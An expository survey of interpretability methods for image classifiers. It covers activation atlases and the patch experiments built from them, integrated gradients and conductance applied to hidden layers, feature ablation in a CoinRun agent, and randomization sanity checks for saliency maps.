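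In the atlas for mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, the icons change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. People, printed text and fruit have their own regions. The borders between cells are partly arbitrary. UMAP and the similar algorithm t-SNE can produce different layouts, and Carter and colleagues warn that averaging can hide important features if the grid size is badly chosen.

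### What an averaged score means

A cell's label is the class whose logit that kind of activation raises most on average. This may be a class that merely tends to appear in the same surroundings as what the icon shows. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so cells with icons of people are labeled with things people hold or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Cells that show only water support "starfish" and "sea lion", and some support "hippopotamus".

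Carter and colleagues describe the averaging as "marginalizing over contexts". An activation's effect on a logit varies with the photograph, and the average keeps only the consistent part of that effect. Suppose a cell contains two activations of a single channel, 1 from one photograph and 3 from another, and the logit's derivatives are 3 and −1 respectively. The scores are 3 and −3, which average to 0, even though the activations affected the logit in both photographs.

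The cell's score also differs from the score of its average activation. In this example the average activation is 2 and the average derivative is 1, which would give a score of 2 instead of 0. The article is inconsistent about which score the labels show. Its opening caption describes them as the approximate effect of the average activation vector, but its description of the method averages the individual scores. The two scores agree if the gradient is the same in every photograph, as it is at mixed5b. In earlier layers they can differ, so the label may not match the icon, which comes from the average vector.

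Labels are weakest in early layers. A texture such as stripes is weak evidence for any class without its surroundings, so its effects on a logit largely cancel over many photographs. Every cell still gets a label, because one of the 1,000 averages is always the largest. If the averages were pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest would typically be about 0.3. Carter and colleagues call the top classes in early layers "fairly arbitrary" and report that labels are somewhat chaotic even in parts of mixed4c. The network may still use a texture whose label is weak, because a weak label shows only that the texture has no consistent effect on any one class.

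Grouping activations by their effects can reduce the cancellation. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) does this for a single feature inside a network. It arranges images by their attribution vectors for that feature, then averages those vectors within each cell. Images in which similar activations have opposite effects can therefore fall in different cells. The method also runs each icon back through the network to check how strongly it activates the feature.

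In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether the labels match what experts see in the icons, using a network that classifies microscope images of tissue. They averaged the same dot-product scores in each cell and asked four pathologists to classify the icons. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For nine types of colorectal tissue, the pathologists agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.58, and the class scores agreed with them about as well. The pathologists' kappa was 0.82 for a few broad groups of cancer but only 0.11 for eleven specific cancers, where the scores also matched their judgments less well.

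The scores can therefore identify broad, visually distinct classes about as well as a pathologist looking at the icon. This doesn't show that the network relies on the pattern in the icon. Gustav and colleagues present the images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

### "Fireboat" in two layers

To study a single class, Carter and colleagues set each icon's opacity by its cell's score for that class. Icons for cells that contribute a lot are clearly visible, and icons for cells that contribute little or count against the class disappear. Their main example is "fireboat".

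*Activation Atlas* begins with mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, where the attribution scores are exact and averaging loses no context. In mixed4d, three layers earlier, the scores are only linear approximations, and the pattern is quite different. The visible icons form separate clusters of windows, cranes and water, which look like parts that later layers could combine into a fireboat.

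The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so its role in recognising fireboats would not be visible from its top label alone. When the researchers displayed the scores for "streetcar" in the same atlas, the clearest difference was in the surroundings, which were buildings for streetcars and water for fireboats. They admit that they cherry-picked the clusters for this comparison. "Sandbar" shows a similar change with depth. Sand and water have separate icons in mixed4c, both with high scores for the class, and share one icon in mixed5b.

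The article sums up the example as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'", but the average scores don't show that the network adds these parts up. A later unit might instead respond only when windows and water appear together, like the unit that needed both a floppy ear and a snout. The atlas also doesn't record which features occurred together, because it takes only one position from each photograph. Carter and colleagues list this among its limitations.

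### Predictions from pairs of classes

The researchers also made atlases from only the activations that matter for a chosen class. Keeping only activations whose highest score is for that class removes fish from the "snorkel" atlas, since fish support other classes more. Keeping every activation with a large score for the class brings them back. These atlases can also include background. In Google's blog post on the atlases, the one for "ibex" includes rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur.

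To compare two similar classes, they placed each icon horizontally by its score for one class minus its score for the other. Icons at the far left or right therefore show what most distinguishes the classes, according to the scores. Three of these comparisons turned up something unexpected:

| Comparison | Feature that favours the second class | What else the feature supports | Suggested reason |
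| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snorkel, scuba diver | Something round, shiny and metallic | Steam locomotive | It resembles an air tank |
| Grey whale, great white shark | Red stitching on a white ball | Baseball | It resembles white teeth and a pink mouth |
| Frying pan, wok | Noodles | Carbonara | More training photographs show noodles in woks than in frying pans |

In the first two cases, the network seems to use one detector for two unrelated things that look alike. The noodles are a different problem. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* points out that noodles are correlated with woks but do not make a pan a wok, and compares this to the errors behind unfair or biased models.

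Each comparison predicts that adding the feature to a photograph of the first class will push the network toward the second. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

The scores can explain why the prediction changes to great white shark before it changes to baseball. Suppose the logits for the original photograph are 10 for grey whale, 8 for great white shark and 0 for baseball. Suppose also that each position the ball occupies in mixed5b adds 1 to the shark logit and 2 to the baseball logit, and that covering part of the photograph has no other effect. A ball that occupies three positions gives logits of 10, 11 and 6, so the model predicts shark, because the shark logit started only 2 below the whale logit. A ball that occupies ten positions gives 10, 18 and 20, so the model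 predicts baseball.

The noodles lowered the network's confidence in "frying pan" less than the other patches had lowered its confidence in the original class. Carter and colleagues explain this after the fact by noting that the noodle icons lay closer to the middle of the comparison, where the two scores differ less. This is the closest they come to checking whether the size of a score predicts the size of an effect.

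### Testing the patches

The examples above are single photographs, so the researchers ran a larger test. For each comparison, they pasted ten patches, including the one from the example, into 1,000 ImageNet training images of the original class. The patches changed the top class to the predicted one in about 40% of images, and in about 50% when the researchers chose the most effective of the four corners and the most effective size for each image. Success varied widely between patches. According to OpenAI, the noodles worked 45% of the time and some other patches worked up to 93% of the time.

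A patch could succeed just by covering part of the whale, so the researchers compared each one with a patch of random noise. This controls for the effect of covering the whale, but it doesn't test whether many other objects would work as well as a baseball. A fairer comparison would also include photographs of objects that were not chosen using the atlas.

That possibility is serious for classes as similar as these. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automatically searched for patches on ResNet-18, another ImageNet classifier. They paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. For all but one of these 5,000 pairs, they found a natural image that, used as a patch, changed the classification of at least one photograph to the intended class. It is therefore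 easy to find a patch that works on some photograph, but only 6.9% of the patches they selected worked on at least half of the photographs. The rate was 10.4% for pieces cut from photographs of the target class itself and screened just as strictly.

Patches rarely work between unrelated classes. When the same researchers tried to turn items of clothing into traffic-related objects such as fire engines, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs. In Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, pasting in a small picture of a randomly chosen target class gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024. A pasted object therefore doesn't automatically determine the classification, and the baseball probably succeeded partly because the network already treated whales and sharks as similar.

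The success rates are also only an indirect test of the attribution scores. A person interpreted an icon and chose a photograph to paste, so a patch could succeed because the icon was informative even if the score was inaccurate, or fail because the photograph was a poor choice even if the score was accurate. The score also approximates the effect of removing an activation from a photograph where it occurred, whereas the patch adds an object to a photograph that lacked it. A direct test would compare scores with patch effects for many icons, including ones with low scores.

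The experiment supports using averaged scores to generate hypotheses. Without the atlas, few people would think to test whether a baseball makes the network classify a whale as a shark, and the prediction held often enough to take seriously. Carter and colleagues make only modest claims for the experiment. They tested one network, and they note that some comparisons reveal no patches like the baseball and that some icons have no effect. They expected a different approach to find patches more systematically.

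The 2022 search by Casper and colleagues first generated artificial patches that fooled the network, then looked among 265,457 natural images for those that produced similar activations, and tested the best 300. It found working patches for all nine ImageNet attacks of this kind that the researchers knew from earlier work, including three from the activation atlas article. In most of the nine cases, some of the patches showed features similar to the original ones. The search used a different network, so weaknesses of this kind are not peculiar to GoogLeNet. It confirmed the weaknesses without using attribution scores, so it doesn't confirm the attribution scores first used to find them.

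The atlas can show only features that occur in the images it samples. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that this dependence on a dataset is one reason interpretability tools have found comparatively few unknown bugs. With the baseball patch, the researchers partly got around this limit by combining features that the atlas had sampled from separate photographs. But the atlas would not reveal a weakness triggered by an object that appears nowhere in the sample.

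## Integrated gradients applied to hidden layers

The dot-product scores behind the activation atlas are exact at GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer but only estimates in earlier ones, because they rely on the gradient staying constant as the activations shrink to zero. Integrated gradients avoids this requirement by averaging the gradient along a path from zero to the actual hidden-layer activations, so the scores have a known total at any depth.

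### From zero to the actual activations

Let A(x) be the activations of a chosen layer for the image x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the output is F(A(x)). If we write a for A(x), the score of unit j is

scoreⱼ = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aⱼ (αa) dα

This is the pixel formula with activations in place of pixels and zero as the baseline, so the proof of completeness carries over:

Σⱼ scoreⱼ = F(A(x)) − F(0)

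F(0), the output when every unit in the layer is at zero, is usually not 0 because later layers have biases. The single-point product, aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ(a), uses only the gradient at the end of the path, and its total can be far too small or far too large.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give an example of each error, using a layer with a single unit whose activation is y:

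| Rest of the network | Activation | Rise in output from y = 0 | Single-point product | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min(y, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(y − 1) | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The first case is saturation again. In the second the ReLU has only just switched on, and the product treats it as if it had been on all along. (The paper prints max for min in the first example, and in the second it puts the activation just below 1, where both scores would be 0. The table uses versions for which the argument works.)

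### A straight path or a curved one

Dhamdhere and colleagues don't take the straight line through the hidden layer. They brighten the photograph from black, as the pixel-level method does, and follow each hidden unit as its activation changes. The resulting score, which they call conductance, is the part of the pixels' integrated gradients that passes through the unit. Their formula adds up, over all pixels i, the integral of

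(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂aⱼ × ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified this. By the chain rule, the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ over the pixels is just the rate at which aⱼ changes as the photograph brightens, so

conductanceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aⱼ × (daⱼ/dα) dα

Conductance is therefore integrated gradients in the hidden layer, taken along the curved path of activations that the network produces for the dimmed photographs. The scores sum to the output for the photograph minus the output for the black image.

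The two paths can divide the same total differently. Suppose one detector's activation equals the brightness α, while another's is ReLU(2α − 1), which stays at 0 until half brightness. Both reach 1 at full brightness. Let the rest of the network be ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), the unit that is active only when both detectors are. On the curved path, this unit switches on at α = 2/3, when the activations are 2/3 and 1/3. The first then rises by 1/3 and the second by 2/3, and these increases are their conductances.

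| Method | First detector | Second detector | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-point product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight path | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Curved path (conductance) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average gradient on the curved path × total change | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last row is a hybrid that researchers use on language models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes it as an approximation to conductance. It gives every gradient on the path the same weight, whereas conductance weights each one by how far the activation moves at that step. Here the hybrid loses a third of the total.

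The curved path gives more credit to the detector that responds late, which is hard to justify if the delay reflects only how the detector handles dim images. A unit's activation may also rise and then fall as the photograph brightens. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the path can then double back, so the uniqueness theorems that assume monotonic paths don't cover conductance.

### Removing channels from classifiers

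Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet by switching off channels and measuring the drop in the top class's logit. They used 100 photographs and the ten highest-scoring channels in each. The correlation between score and drop was 0.92 for the single-point product, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for the activation alone. They had expected the product to do well, because removing one channel at a time resembles taking a derivative.

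When they removed channels together, in order of conductance, the predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels. They also trained small classifiers on a few selected channels, to see whether channels with high average scores for a class help to recognise it. With five channels, the accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for the product. With twenty, it was 88% and 84%. This favours conductance, though a channel can predict a class even if the network doesn't rely on that channel.

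In another test, integration made almost no difference. Shrikumar and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits and reset the tenth of a layer's units that had moved furthest from their values for a black image. They then compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. In the second, it was 255.5 and 255.3. They warn against generalising from this, because the simpler method fails when a network saturates. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) replaces the gradients in Grad-CAM with integrated ones and reports better maps for images whose outputs are near saturation.

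Lundstrom and colleagues used the method to identify the hidden units that account for one region of a pixel map. In a photograph of two traffic lights, the pixel scores were concentrated on the right one. They scored the units of a convolutional layer in ResNet-152 for that region alone and removed the top 1%. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the pixel scores moved to the left light. The removed units accounted for the highlighted region, but the network didn't need them because the left light was enough to classify the image.

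### A network that plays CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates a new level each time, so a network can't succeed by memorising levels. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on about two billion time steps of the game. The network receives a single image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier ones. It outputs scores for the possible moves and a value, which estimates the chance of completing the level, with later success counting for less.

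The researchers explained the value with hidden-layer integrated gradients. They chose the third of five convolutional layers, where they found the clearest object detectors, and averaged the gradient at ten points on the straight path, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. A positive score indicates something good for the player, such as a visible coin, and a negative score indicates something bad, such as a nearby enemy. The scores were concentrated in a few places. In one example, ten of the thousands of position-channel combinations made up more than 80% of the total absolute score.

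The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization to find groups of channels that act together. Olah and colleagues had applied this method to the activations of a single photograph. The researchers instead applied it to a table of attribution scores, with one row for each position in each of a few thousand game images. Because the method can't handle negative entries, they split the table into its positive and negative parts, flipped the sign of the negative part, and stacked the two vertically.

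Groups computed from thousands of images stay the same throughout a game, so a colour can stand for "buzzsaw" or "coin" in every frame. Factorizing scores instead of activations also changes which groups appear, because a channel that responds strongly to an irrelevant part of the background gets low scores and doesn't take up one of the few groups.

The display helped explain some errors. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame, when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared beside a wall and activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw. The researchers found these cases by looking for frames where the value changed unexpectedly.

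### Blinding the player to buzzsaws

A stronger test is to remove a feature and see what happens in the game. If v is a group's list of channel strengths, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/|v|²

removes the component of the activations along v and leaves all perpendicular components unchanged. The researchers built P into the weights of the next layer. Each group consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit came close to disconnecting that channel. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the player had collided with when it failed:

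| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures 34 times as frequent and left the other failures about the same. The second edit was less specific. Failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can change direction.

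The last row gives the failure rate for a player that can't see buzzsaws at all. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that this blindness causes. Repeated edits raised that share to about 50% before they began to harm other abilities. A high score therefore identified a feature that mattered, but the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways that the group labelled "buzzsaw" doesn't capture.

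The test is better evidence for the choice of features than for the size of the scores. The researchers computed scores for the value but measured failures, which depend on the moves. They also didn't compare the edits with edits chosen from activations or single-point products, so the result can't show that integration was necessary.

### Unexpected signs

Some scores had the wrong sign. In one image, the buzzsaw feature had a negative score at one position, as expected, and a positive score at the position next to it. The researchers' best guess is that features that usually occur together can share credit in arbitrary ways.

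In their example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both options give the same prediction whenever the coin and wall are visible together, so training does little to favor one over the other. In the second case, the wall gets a negative score even though walls are a sign of success.

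The wall's score of −1 would be correct. The example is linear, so the single-point product and integrated gradients both give 3 and −1, and hiding the wall alone would raise the value by 1 point. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network treats long walls as dangerous. Scores were also strange in frames with extreme outputs. In the frame with the imagined buzzsaw, most features had large positive and negative scores at once, which the researchers could not fully explain.

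### Contribution modes in ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Joshua Melander and colleagues at Stanford searched for groups of channels on a much larger scale. They ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through ResNet-50 and computed each hidden unit's contribution to the top logit using ten integration steps. This took 293 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 for a version of the single-point product. They then summed the contributions over positions to get one number per channel for each image.

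Melander and colleagues decomposed these contributions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few components. Its first part converts an image's channel contributions into one loading per component and sets every loading below a threshold to zero. Its second part multiplies each remaining loading by a fixed, non-negative list of channel strengths, called a mode, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt contributions match the originals. There were three times as many modes as channels, but each image used only a few, and the modes accounted for 85% of the variance on average. Melander and colleagues used only the positive contributions, so the modes describe what supports a prediction and leave out what counts against it.

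The autoencoder never received the class labels, but many modes matched a class. In the middle layers, they did so more closely than modes learned in the same way from activations. For each class, the researchers took the best-matching mode and tested its strongest channels in two ways:

- **Ablation.** They removed these channels. If the network needs them for the class, accuracy should fall for that class and not for others.
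- **Preservation.** They kept these channels and removed the rest of the layer. If the channels are sufficient, the network should still recognise the class.

Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could classify black widows and little else. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than activation modes did, and removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate a class. The effect of ablation increased sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks.

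The contrast was larger in ViT-B, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In its deeper half, removing the channels that activation modes had selected for a class harmed other classes more than that class. Evidently, a channel can be most active for a class that it counts against. But removal was less effective overall than in ResNet-50. The contributions within a single attention or feed-forward layer also don't sum to the output, because some information bypasses the layer.

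These comparisons show that it helps to account for the rest of the network, which activations don't do. They are weaker evidence that integration helps, because the single-point product also accounts for the rest of the network. Melander and colleagues note that this product requires less computation, which makes large-scale analysis practical.

### The argument from coordinates

The experiments do not show why the path should be straight. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post from an AI safety organisation, offers a theoretical reason. It starts from four standard axioms (implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity) and adds a fifth, consistency under coordinate transformations. If we rotate a hidden layer's axes so that the first points along the activation vector, all other coordinates are zero, and the fifth axiom requires the first to get the whole score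 and the others none. The post argues that this axiom matters more for hidden layers than for pixels, because a hidden layer has no obvious natural axes.

The straight path from the zero baseline to the activation vector meets the requirement that coordinates with zero activation receive zero attribution. Every point on the path is a multiple of the activation vector, so those coordinates stay at zero throughout.

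Other paths can fail. Suppose two detectors each have activation 1, and we describe them by their sum, s = a₁ + a₂, and their difference, t = a₁ − a₂. These are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. The difference is 0 at both ends of the path. Suppose also that the rest of the network computes s × t², and that the path switches on the first detector before the second. Then t rises to 1 and returns to 0, s gets a score of 2/3, and t gets a score of −2/3. Switching the detectors on in the opposite order gives the same scores, so averaging over the two orders doesn't help. On the straight path, both scores are 0.

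The post's proof generalises this. It constructs a function for which every steady path except the straight one gives a positive score to some direction perpendicular to the activation vector. No steady path gives such a direction a negative score, so the positive scores can't cancel. An average of paths therefore gives every perpendicular direction a score of zero only if all the paths are straight.

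The argument is incomplete. It uses Friedman's theorem to show that the first four axioms allow only steady paths and their averages, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that for neural networks this also requires non-decreasing positivity. Whether a function is non-decreasing depends on the axes, so adding this condition to repair the proof brings back the preferred axes that the argument was meant to avoid.

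The fifth axiom is also weaker than it looks. If a method may choose a new path after we rotate the axes, any monotone path satisfies the axiom, because a coordinate that starts and ends at zero stays at zero. The axiom excludes paths other than the straight line only if the path must remain the same curve in every set of axes, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about the pixel-level theorems, each of which fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

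The premise about axes is also doubtful in the network types discussed here, because a ReLU treats each channel separately. One commenter on the post saw no need for completeness and no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Another replied that numbers without a fixed total hardly count as attributions.

Another difficulty is that the axiom always makes the activation vector the direction that mattered for a single image, whatever the network computes. Apollo Research accepts this and looks for structure across many images instead. It takes the root mean square of the scores so that positive and negative scores don't cancel, but the resulting averages no longer satisfy completeness.

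In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) chose new axes for each layer and used integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer. For layers with d features, testing every pair by removal would take d² forward passes, whereas integrated gradients needs about d backward passes for each step on the path. They skipped the integral because, if the biases count as activations that shrink along with the rest, a ReLU layer's gradient is constant along the path and the single-point product gives the same scores. The new axes gave sparser interactions than principal components, a standard choice of axes, on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, but brought no substantial improvement on two language models.

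### States the network never enters

The straight path includes points where every activation is, for example, a tenth of its value for a photograph. In a ReLU network without biases, if black is encoded as 0, the photograph dimmed to a tenth of its brightness produces these activations. Dimming scales every activation by the same factor, so the straight path and the curved path coincide. With biases, the two paths differ, and there may be no image that produces the scaled activations.

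This can affect the scores. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), and a₁ + a₂ is at least 1 for every real image. The unit is then always off for real images, so deleting it would never change a prediction. At (1, 1), the single-point product correctly gives both detectors 0. But the unit is on for the first half of the straight path from zero, so integrated gradients gives each detector −1/2. These scores satisfy completeness because they sum to −1, the change in the unit's output along the path, but they reflect a response that no real image triggers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for such a unit, which is inactive for natural activations but affects behaviour once an intervention moves them elsewhere.

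This is less serious if zero is a normal value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies language models, calls zero an arbitrary value for a component and lists alternatives, such as the component's average activation. The evidence is more favourable to zero in image networks with ReLUs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages.

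Every photograph activates something in a layer, so a baseline that sets the whole layer to zero doesn't correspond to any photograph. The CoinRun researchers defended their baseline by noting that F(0) was of the same order as the average value. That makes the total attribution easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the gradients between zero and the actual activations are typical of the network. The curved path avoids activations that no image can produce, but it relies on very dark photographs, which are rare in the training data.

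## Randomizing the network's weights and labels

An attribution map that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. If the map looks the same afterwards, it can't help anyone find a fault in the original network.

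### From the top layer down

The main experiment used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network in 17 stages, from the logits toward the pixels. At each stage they replaced the weights, biases and normalization settings of one more block with random values, then recomputed the maps for the same photographs. By the end of the last stage, they had replaced everything the network had learned. In a second version they randomized one layer at a time and left the others at their trained values.

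They compared each new map with the original in four ways. The first two use rank correlation, which orders the pixels in each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One uses the signed scores and the other uses their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

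The plain gradient's maps changed substantially, and Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's did too. But the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which did worst in the experiment.

### Guided backpropagation

Ordinary backpropagation passes a derivative back through a ReLU only if the unit is active. Guided backpropagation also requires the derivative to be positive. If two active units receive derivatives of 0.4 and −0.5, the guided rule passes on 0.4 and 0. The resulting maps show crisp outlines of objects.

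These outlines barely changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray. The guided maps looked almost the same whether the network was trained or completely random.

Part of the original result came from a bug. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a coding error had kept the guided maps identical even after the randomization reached the early layers. The main finding still held after the correction. In their own tests on VGG-16, guided maps stayed the same when they randomized the last layer, and stayed very similar when they also randomized convolutional layers.

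A network with two pixels as input shows how a map can fail to reflect the weights in later layers. The network has eight hidden ReLU units, two for each of the weight pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair of identical units, one has an output weight of 1 and the other −1, so they cancel and the network outputs 0 for every image. For the image (1, 0), the units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive output weights, so the map is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), a brighter copy of the image. For (0, 1) the map is (0, 2), and for (1, 1) it is (1, 1). The plain gradient is correctly (0, 0) for all three images.

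The copying happens because a unit is active only if its weights point partly in the direction of the image. Summing the weights of many active units reinforces that direction, and the other directions cancel. In the plain gradient, positive and negative derivatives cancel the image's direction too. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the result to other methods with modified backward rules and to any random weights that favour no direction.

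On their account, random weights leave the cancellation intact, but deleting most of the weights should disrupt it and change the maps. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, or one row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. In a trained network, the weights favour some directions, and the maps lose background such as leaves but keep the outline of the bird. Guided maps therefore depend on the network to some extent, because they depend on which units are active.

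Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen one, and most methods with modified backward rules produced almost the same map for both. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one variant of LRP produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT was the only method they tested in this family that passed. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other as they propagate backward through the network.

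### The picture and the signs

In the integrated gradients maps for a junco, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird after randomizing several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation of absolute scores and the SSIM also stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. Gradient times input behaved the same way.

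A linear model, f(x) = w · x, shows the cause. Its gradient is w everywhere, so the integrated-gradients score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

(The paper prints half of this, because an extra α slipped into the integral. Completeness rules that out, since the halved scores would sum to only half the difference between the outputs.) If we randomize w, the gradient map becomes pure noise. The integrated-gradients map becomes noise multiplied by the image, and the image remains visible. With a black baseline and four pixels, the scores might be:

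| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Original weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random weight | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Original score | 0 | −10 | 40 | 160 |
| Score with random weights | 0 | 10 | 80 | −160 |

Without signs, both networks' attributions rank the pixels in the same order, from darkest to brightest, so the rank correlation is 1. With signs, it is −0.4 here and would average 0 over many pixels with random signs.

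In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured how much of the similarity comes from the image. Both had helped invent integrated gradients, and they were replying to an earlier workshop version of the sanity checks. In a typical image of a handwritten digit, almost 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score 0 for any network, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute scores toward 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation after randomization dropped to about 0.4. Two random vectors, each multiplied by the same digit, have a correlation of 0.42, so the image alone accounts for the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

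They blame the display rather than the scores, and recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. In their maps of an "8", parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative as they randomized the network. Rescaling each map also hides that its total shrinks toward zero. Both sides agree on the numbers, and the practical conclusion depends on which form of the map is used. The signed scores clearly depend on the network, but a heatmap of their absolute values can look right even when the network is random. The GoogLeNet maps of 2017 scaled the brightness of the photograph by the scores, which adds the image to the map a second time.

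A user can also drop the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and look at the average gradient alone. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this for an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third stage of randomization on, and their SSIM with the original was almost half as high as with the factor. The signed rank correlation was near zero either way. They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor to see how much of the map comes from the input image. The average gradient alone does not satisfy completeness, and it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

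The problem is weaker in text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, so the word scores after randomization were dissimilar to the original ones even with the factor included.

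*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead makes the classes compete for each pixel. It reports that on VGG-19 the resulting map went almost blank when only the last layer was random, whereas gradient times input still showed the bird. This is weak evidence that the original map was accurate, because any one of 1,000 random classes will rarely win a pixel, so the competition should produce a nearly blank map.

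### Networks trained on permuted labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. Such a network has memorized its training set and does no better than guessing on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to what the images show. If a map for a medical scan looks the same whether the network learned real diagnoses or shuffled ones, it can't be used to explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

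Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still clearly recognizable in them. They warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

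### Edges without training

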